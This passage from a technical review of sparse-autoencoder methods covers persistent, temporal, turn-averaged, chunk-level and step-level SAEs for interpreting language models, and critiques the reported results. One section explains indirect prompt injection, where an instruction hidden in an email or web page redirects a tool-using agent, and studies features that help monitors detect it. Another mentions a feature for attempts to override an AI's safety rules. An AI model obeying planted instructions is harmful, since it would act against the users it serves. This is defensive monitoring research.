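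Larger models had slower features. Across seven Pythia models, the median rose from 0.125 at 160 million parameters to 0.338 at 12 billion. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models keep track of more context. The SAE could also be responsible, because all the dictionaries had 16,384 features and about 20 new activations per token. These limits are tighter for a larger model, which makes carrying old activations forward more useful. Scaling them with model size could separate the two explanations.

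The coefficients are small even though $R$ is still measurable after 512 tokens, probably because attention has already brought the context into the current activation, where the encoder can detect it again. If the encoder finds a topic at full strength on every token, the state settles at the same value whatever $\lambda$ is, and it settles sooner when $\lambda$ is small. The coefficient therefore shows how much carrying a feature forward helps the SAE, not how long the model represents the feature. The two are related, since features with larger coefficients also had higher median values of $R$.

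### What slow features respond to

Fast features are easier to describe than slow ones. In the table, "slow" means the 1% of features with the largest coefficients, and "fast" means the 50% with the smallest.

| Average autointerpretation score | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The fast examples include features for "function" in JavaScript and "In" at the start of a sentence. The slow examples include features for weather and climate, cosmology, and experiences of discrimination. The slow examples are only loosely representative, because three of the five from Pythia have coefficients between 0.37 and 0.38, too low to be in the slowest 1%.

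The scores use the new activations $a(t)$ rather than the state. This makes the comparison with ordinary SAEs fair, but it doesn't test the slow part of a slow feature's behaviour. A description such as "text about climate" could fit the state well but fail to predict the few tokens on which the encoder adds to the state.

To find out which tokens those are, the researchers sorted the features into fifths by coefficient. For each fifth, they divided each kind of token's share of the activations by its share of all tokens. If punctuation made up 10% of tokens but 15% of a fifth's activations, the ratio would be 1.5. The fastest fifth was active more often than expected on nouns, and the slowest fifth on punctuation and conjunctions.

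Luo and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that language models store a good deal of context at punctuation marks. The sparsity budget may also contribute, because a comma has little content of its own to reconstruct and so leaves more of the budget for features that describe the surrounding text. The slow features given as examples activate most strongly on topical phrases such as "colorectal cancer cases", so someone who read only the strongest activations on a dashboard would miss the ones on commas.

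### Following the subject of a text

Luo and colleagues tested whether slow features track what a text is about. They joined segments of exam questions from five subjects, including astronomy and business ethics, and trained a linear probe to identify the subject at every token. They scored the probe by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

They also tested a simpler alternative, averaging a trained BatchTopK SAE's activations over time with the same update rule. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B.

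| Representation | Order of selection | AUC with 1% of features | AUC with all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Random | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with $\lambda = 0.9$ | Random | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with learned $\lambda_j$ | Slowest first | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | Random | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Persistent SAE | Slowest first | 0.80 | 0.83 |

A probe can predict the subject from the 164 slowest features of the Persistent SAE nearly as well as from the whole dictionary, and almost as well as from features chosen using the subject labels. Learning coefficients for an already trained SAE did not have this effect, so the encoder and the coefficients have to be trained together.

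With all features available, however, the plain average with $\lambda = 0.9$ clearly beat the Persistent SAE. The average reconstructs poorly, explaining only 25% of the variance, or 33% with a retrained decoder, but averaging the features of an ordinary SAE may be enough for someone who only wants to know the subject of a text. The Persistent SAE has the advantage of concentrating the information in a short list of features without losing reconstruction quality.

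In one text covering four subjects, the researchers compared how similar tokens were within a segment and across segments. The difference was 0.57 for the state of the slow features, but only 0.03 for the new activations of the same features. Tokens on the same subject therefore look alike mostly because of the averaging, so the probe is better evidence that the state follows the subject.

### Detecting prompt injections

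Indirect prompt injection is an attack on an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools. An attacker hides an instruction in an email or web page that the agent will read. A monitor may need to retain the instruction for hundreds of tokens, since the agent might act on it much later.

Luo and colleagues used recorded runs, with and without injections, of agents based on Llama-3.3-70B doing banking, travel and office tasks. They included only failed attacks, because a successful one often ends in an obvious action, such as a money transfer, that a probe could detect instead. They then ran Gemma 2 2B on the records. They trained a probe to recognise injections at the last token of the untrusted text and applied it, without retraining, at distances of up to 350 tokens.

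At the last token of the untrusted text, fast features and ordinary SAEs gave the strongest signal. At later tokens, their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow features kept a clearer signal. This is probably because the model's later activations still contain traces of the attack, which renew the slow features' state. The agent might also have commented on the suspicious instruction, which would give the encoder new evidence. The slow features probably do not store the injection the whole time, since even with $\lambda = 0.99$, only 3% of a state would remain after 350 tokens, and the slow examples have lower coefficients than that.

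The researchers then asked the monitor whether to flag the run while changing the monitor's activations along the direction the probe had learned. The slow-feature direction moved the answer towards "yes" more strongly and consistently than any other, while directions from other SAEs had little effect or moved it towards "no". Without this change, the monitor's answers had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than guessing. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the answer, but not that the monitor was using it to make sound judgments.

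These results come from an outside monitor that reads a finished record. The researchers did not change the agent's activations, so the results don't show that slow features influence whether an agent obeys an injection.

### Conflicting results on smoothness

For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs, whose contrastive loss should make the high-level features smoother than the low-level ones. They measured smoothness by the largest jump, as Bhalla and colleagues did, so lower values mean smoother features.

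| Model | Original, high-level | Original, low-level | Retrained, high-level | Retrained, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The two studies agree on Gemma but found opposite orders on Pythia. A general mistake in the retraining is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement, though something may have gone wrong only on Pythia.

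Part of the problem may be that the measure depends on activation size. A topic feature that stays near 20 for a hundred tokens and dips once to 10 has a largest jump of 10, so it counts as less smooth than a token feature that is active only once, at 8. If the retrained high-level features had larger activations, they could score worse without changing more often. The contrastive loss would not prevent this, because it compares activations by cosine similarity, which ignores their size. The length of the test texts also matters, because a feature that is active often has more chances to make one large jump in a long text.

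*Beyond Token Scale* trains its version of the Temporal SAE with a weight of 0.8 on the full reconstruction and 0.2 on the high-level reconstruction, whereas the published loss of Bhalla and colleagues adds the two equally. This difference probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the lower weight on the high-level reconstruction gives the contrastive term relatively more influence on the high-level features, which should make them smoother.

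Activation size is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. $R$ is a ratio, so it does not depend on the size of a feature's activations, yet Luo and colleagues report that it did not clearly separate the Temporal SAE's two groups. The safest reading is that the contrastive loss does not guarantee a slow group in every training run. Training several Temporal SAEs from different random starts and comparing them with a measure that adjusts for activation size would show how often the loss produces one.

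The same measure makes the slow features of Persistent SAEs look too smooth, because the update rule shrinks their jumps by multiplying each new activation by $1-\lambda$. On Gemma, these features score 0.034 on the state but 0.263 on the new activations, which is rougher than the 0.202 for fast features.

### Timescales and the two families of context features

The learned coefficients have no natural dividing point between local and high-level context features, so any cut-off, including the 1% used by Luo and colleagues, is chosen for convenience. When they plotted the exam questions using the slowest 1% of features, the subjects formed separate clusters. As they widened the set to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, the clusters gradually mixed.

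A continuous scale suits features that differ only in duration, but Kissane and colleagues defined local context features by their clear endings. A fixed coefficient cannot produce a clear ending. If a feature for "Which" questions had a half-life of ten tokens, half of its state would remain ten tokens after the question mark. To end with the question, the feature would need a small coefficient and an encoder that is active on every token of the question. It would then rank among the fast features, next to features for single words. A topic feature might rank there too if the encoder can easily detect the topic on every token.

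The coefficient therefore cannot replace the distinction between the two families. The persistence measure is more useful for telling them apart, because a question feature should lose its persistence within a few dozen tokens, while a topic feature should keep some for hundreds. But questions differ in length, so averaging over them would blur the drop at the end of each question. Researchers would have to measure the projection from the question mark onwards to see it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their SAE cannot reset a feature when the context changes, and suggest more flexible update rules as future work.

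## Encoding whole passages instead of single tokens

A Persistent SAE carries activations forward, but it still produces a new code (a list of feature activations) at every token. Three methods from 2026 produce one code for a whole span of text, such as a turn in a conversation, a step in a solution or a chunk of an article. A topic then uses one active feature per span instead of one per token.

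Two of the methods first average the model's activations over the span. Suppose the earlier "brand" example is part of a 100-token passage. The pet direction has strength 2 on every token, the question direction has strength 3 on ten tokens, and the direction for the word "brand" has strength 6 on one token. As before, leaving out a direction adds the square of its strength to the error.

| Direction | Strength at "brand" | Error if left out | Strength in the average | Error if left out |
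|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token "brand" | 6 | 36 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Inside a "Which" question | 3 | 9 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Text about pets | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Averaging over a passage makes the topic, rather than individual words, the most important thing to reconstruct. Language, format and tone also survive because they last as long as the topic. Some wording remains too, since a word that makes up 5% of the passage keeps 5% of its strength in the average.

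### One code for a turn of dialogue

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged activations over each message in a conversation. Their main SAE has 32,768 features and was trained on activations from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, for about 1.6 million replies by an AI assistant. About 128 features are active for each reply. An ordinary SAE with 128 active features per token would produce 64,000 activations for a 500-token reply, far too many to read.

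Each SAE was more accurate on the kind of input it was trained on. On averages, the turn-averaged SAE's error was 0.10 of the squared size of the activations, compared with 0.36 for a per-token SAE. On single tokens, the per-token SAE's error was 0.16 and the turn-averaged SAE's was 1.80, which is worse than always guessing zero.

In one example, the assistant wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The per-token features concern digits and arithmetic, while one turn-averaged feature is described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The SAE may be detecting the mistake, but the feature could also respond to any puzzle of this kind, which the assistant often gets wrong. Running the model on the same puzzle with the correct answer, 88, would help distinguish these explanations.

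To compare the SAEs on 2,000 replies, Der and colleagues had Claude summarize each reply in 24 fields, such as topic, tone and intent. A judge model then chose which of two lists of feature descriptions matched the summary more completely. The turn-averaged list won an average of 87.9% of comparisons, but that average includes comparisons with two weak lists from a hybrid SAE. Against a list of the per-token features with the highest single activations, it won 79.7%. In a shorter, more informal account in *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) put the preference over per-token features at 77%.

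The order reversed when the judge had to use a reply's features to pick it out of ten candidates. The judge succeeded 95.0% of the time with per-token features and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones, because rare words make a particular text easier to identify.

The coverage result depends heavily on the judge. When the researchers wrote the opening of the judge's answer in advance, a common way to control the format, turn-averaged features won only 49.1% of comparisons. A smaller judge model preferred them 62.7% of the time without this opening and 82.7% with it. The descriptions also came from different prompts. For per-token features, the prompt marked individual tokens, which probably led the describing model to write more about words and less about tone or intent. A comparison based on numerical text similarity didn't use a judge but relied on the same descriptions, and turn-averaged features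 led only slightly (0.66 against 0.65 and 0.62).

The turn-averaged SAE also found suitable features for two documents about 150 times as long as its average training example. In one, a 27,000-token financial report, it identified macroeconomics, which the per-token SAE missed. The researchers chose these two documents from about 50, so the results show that the method can work at this length, but not how often it does.

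Having fewer features also shrinks attribution graphs, which estimate how features in one layer affect features in later layers and the output. For a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens, a graph covering four layers would have about 5,000 nodes instead of 128,000. In a 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense, the researchers traced the output back to a feature for attempts to override an AI's safety rules. They could not find a similar path with per-token features.

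That path came from one conversation, and the researchers assembled it by hand. A more systematic test paired a 12-paragraph system prompt with eight questions, each related to one paragraph. Attribution to the relevant paragraph rose every time, but by about the same amount for all the SAEs (0.3 to 1.9 percentage points). Turn-averaged graphs also predicted the effects of changing features less accurately than per-token graphs did, so their main advantage is that people can read them.

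### Reconstructing a chunk or predicting its neighbour

Averaging changes the SAE's input, but the training target also matters. *Beyond Token Scale* (September 2026) tests the two choices separately, using activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each dictionary has 65,536 features, of which an average of 128 are active at once. The training text contains one billion tokens, split into pairs of neighbouring chunks, A and B, each 32 to 512 tokens long.

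Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations over the two chunks, and let $\hat{y}(\mu_A)$ be the SAE's output when it reads $\mu_A$. Leaving out a term that prevents dead features, the first two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert \hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A \rVert_2^2\Big).$$

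Mean-Chunk reconstructs the chunk it reads, while Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbouring chunk, in both directions. Joint-Chunk does both. For neighbouring chunks A and B, it reconstructs A from the whole code and predicts B from the first half of the dictionary. In the main experiments, reconstruction gets 80% of the weight. The language model processes the chunks separately so that attention cannot carry information from A into the activations of B.

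To see why predicting a neighbour discards wording, suppose that both averages contain the same topic $t$ but unrelated wording:

$$\mu_A = t + w_A, \qquad \mu_B = t + w_B.$$

If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are at right angles, the errors are:

| Information in the code for A | Error in reconstructing A | Error in predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | $\lVert w_A \rVert^2$ | $\lVert w_B \rVert^2$ |
| Topic and wording | 0 | $\lVert w_A \rVert^2 + \lVert w_B \rVert^2$ |

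Features for A's wording therefore lower the Mean-Chunk loss and raise the Cross-Chunk loss. Neighbouring chunks in real text also share an author, a layout and many recurring terms, and the Cross-Chunk loss favours features for these just as much as features for the topic.

Neighbouring chunks are quite predictable. A dense network, with no limit on active features, explained 68% of the variance in the neighbour's average. Joint-Chunk explained 67%, along with 93% of the variance in its own chunk. Giving more weight to the neighbour lowered the variance explained in its own chunk to 90% without improving the result for the neighbour.

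### A census of high-level features

The researchers then counted how many features represent something more than wording. They drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. For each feature, they selected ten passages from different documents where it was strongly active. A language model judged the passages but was not told which SAE the feature came from or how strong the activations were.

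A feature passed if one meaning or function best explained at least six of the ten passages and no surface rule was enough by itself.

| SAE | Features that passed |
|---|---|
| Mean-Chunk | 34.8% |
| Joint-Chunk, with more weight on the neighbour | 29.5–34.4% |
| BatchTopK | 17.2% |
| Temporal | 16.8% |

With 1,000 features per dictionary, the margins of error are about three points or less, so sampling error can't explain the difference. The researchers' own version of the Temporal SAE, which trains neighbouring tokens to have similar codes, did not raise the share of high-level features. The 65% of Mean-Chunk features that failed include both surface features and features with no recognizable pattern.

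The test's format may favour features that respond to whole passages. The published prompt does not mention marking the token where a feature was active. Without such marks, a judge could easily miss a token-level feature for words about pain if each passage contained only one such word.

### Retrieval with little shared wording

If a code represents the subject rather than the wording, it should help match passages on the same subject that use different words. The researchers gave each SAE a chunk and ranked 749 candidates of equal length by how similar their codes were to the chunk's code. One candidate came from the same document as the chunk, and the two shared at most 10% of their combined vocabulary.

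Cross-Chunk ranked the right candidate in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the best token-level method. Guessing would succeed 0.7% of the time. The test resembles Cross-Chunk's training task, since both reward whatever two chunks of one document have in common. The result shows that Cross-Chunk's ability to match chunks carries over to new documents, but some of that ability may come from detecting shared style or layout.

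Sorting scientific papers by field is less similar to the training task. The researchers gave each recent paper the most common field among the ten older papers with the most similar codes. Cross-Chunk was right 77.4% of the time, BatchTopK 74.5%, Temporal 74.4% and Mean-Chunk 73.6%. Averaging alone gave no advantage here, so Cross-Chunk's lead probably comes from predicting the neighbouring chunk.

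### Backtracking without the word "wait"

Ma and colleagues found that supposed reasoning features often respond to words such as "wait". The chunk-level study tested for this problem with five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, which means revising a choice after meeting an obstacle. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" is backtracking without a cue word, while "Please wait by the entrance" has the cue word without the backtracking. The test had three steps:

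1. A language model wrote 500 passages for each kind of reasoning. The researchers used 400 of them to choose one feature per kind from each SAE.
2. They set a threshold for each feature that at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents exceeded.
3. For each of the other 100 passages, the language model wrote one version that kept the reasoning without the cue words and another that kept cue words without the reasoning.

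Mean-Chunk detected backtracking in 66% of the passages without cue words, while both token-level SAEs detected it in under 5%. On the original passages, however, the Temporal SAE had the highest average detection rate across the five kinds of reasoning.

The Temporal SAE's lead seems to come from wording. The researchers also averaged how often a feature detected passages without cue words and how often it correctly rejected passages with only cue words. A feature that never activates would score 50%, because it would detect nothing and reject everything. Temporal scored 25.9%, BatchTopK 46.6% and three versions of Joint-Chunk between 59.2% and 64.0%. Temporal's score means that it wrongly responded to at least 48% of the passages with only cue words, and to more if it detected any of the passages without them.

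The comparison is harder on the token-level SAEs than on Mean-Chunk. The language model had to remove cue words from one version and keep them in the other, and these included the words that had activated the two token-level SAEs. It did not do the same for whatever wording activates the Mean-Chunk feature. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that people may want to find reasoning that lacks the usual words. The result is therefore relevant to search, but the Mean-Chunk feature could still depend on untested surface patterns.

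The results also depend on how detections are scored. A token-level feature counted as detecting a passage if its activation on any single token exceeded the threshold. Averaging activations over chunks of 128 tokens instead made BatchTopK detect 31 percentage points fewer of the original backtracking passages, but reject 24 points more of the passages with only cue words.

Averages can also miss meaning that depends on a few words. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared passages that express causation, contrast or hedging with versions that lack the words marking them. Simple classifiers given activations averaged over 300 to 500 tokens were close to guessing which version they had. The final token's activation and the other ways of summarizing a passage did no better, so averaging is not the only obstacle.

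### Regenerating a step of reasoning

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, do not average activations. They divide a worked solution into steps, usually at punctuation or line breaks, and train a system to regenerate each step's text:

1. An encoder, which starts as a copy of a small language model, reads the earlier steps and the current one. It keeps the vector at the last token.
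2. A sparse layer turns this vector into a code $z$.
3. A decoder, which starts as a copy of the same model, reads the earlier steps and $z$, then writes the current step.

If the step has tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$ and $C$ is the text before it, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(t_i \mid C, z, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The decoder has access to the earlier steps, so $z$ only has to contain what the current step adds. For example, if a step reuses a number from the previous one, $z$ can indicate which number to copy without storing it. By contrast, *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) trains an ordinary SAE to reconstruct the activation at the token that ends each step.

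These codes are not very sparse. On average, 29% of the features are active on a step in the Qwen2.5-0.5B version and 16% in the Llama-3.2-1B version, compared with about 0.2% in the chunk-level SAEs.

Yang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict properties of a step from its code. The table shows results for the Llama version and for an ordinary SAE, with a small network combining its codes over the step. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 harder ones.

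| Property | Simple guess | Token-level SAE | Step-level SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, GSM8K | 70.5% | 74.4% | 80.6% |
| Correctness, MATH-500 | 70.7% | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| Follows logically, MATH-500 | 55.1% | 67.4% | 71.9% |
| Error in predicted length, GSM8K | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.0 |
| Perplexity of first token, GSM8K | 61.0 | 61.6 | 2.7 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the classifier has left, so lower is better. The step-level code is far better at predicting a step's length and first token, which are needed to regenerate the text. It therefore keeps much of the wording that Cross-Chunk is trained to discard. Its advantage in predicting correctness is smaller and disappears on MATH-500.

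The researchers conclude that language models partly know whether a step is correct before they write it. The experiment can't show this, because the encoder's input includes the finished step. Showing it would require a classifier that predicts correctness from the earlier steps alone.

To check that the code contains only new information, the researchers decoded it after an unrelated set of earlier steps. Three judge models rated how independent the resulting text was from the original context, with averages between 4.9 and 5 out of 5. The judges were told to give high scores even to nonsense if it didn't repeat the original context, so these ratings don't show that the code preserved the step's meaning.

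The predictions of correctness modestly improved accuracy when used to choose among sampled answers. The researchers sampled 16 solutions per problem and gave more weight to those the classifier predicted were correct. Compared with a simple majority vote, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46.2% to 46.8% for the Qwen model and from 16.6% to 19.4% for the Llama model. For a much larger model, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, or one more problem out of 30.

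### What a single code leaves out

An average does not record where in the span anything happened. The same activations in a different order give the same average and therefore the same code. Researchers could recover some of this information, because an encoder's calculation before the threshold is linear:

$$w_i \cdot \bar{x} + b_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(w_i \cdot x_t + b_i\big).$$

Each term on the right is one token's contribution to feature $i$, so the researchers could see which tokens contribute most. But an SAE trained only on averages can be unreliable on single tokens, as the reconstruction error of 1.80 shows.

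Losing position information matters most for local context features. If a question takes up a tenth of a passage, the question feature averages only a tenth of its strength, and the code can't show that it switched off at the question mark. Induction features are even harder to recover, because a code for the whole passage doesn't distinguish the second "black" from the first. Step-level codes have the same limitation, since they assign each feature one value for the entire step.

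Der and colleagues tried to keep both kinds of information in a nested SAE. Half of its dictionary learns to reconstruct the average over a turn, while the full dictionary reconstructs each token. The nested SAE's error on single tokens was 0.167, close to the 0.162 of an ordinary SAE, but its lists of features covered the content of a turn less completely than those of either the turn-averaged or the per-token SAE.

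Researchers also have to decide where each span begins and ends. If a span covers two subjects, its average mixes them. Longer spans leave fewer training examples. In the chunk-level study, a billion tokens gave only about 2.5 million pairs of chunks.

All three methods rely on language models for much of their evaluation. In the chunk-level study, DeepSeek models wrote the reasoning passages, rewrote them and judged the features in the census. For the step-level SAE, GPT-4o-mini judged which MATH-500 steps were correct, while the researchers checked the GSM8K answers by calculation. The chunk-level retrieval test needs no judge because the correct answer is the chunk from the same document.
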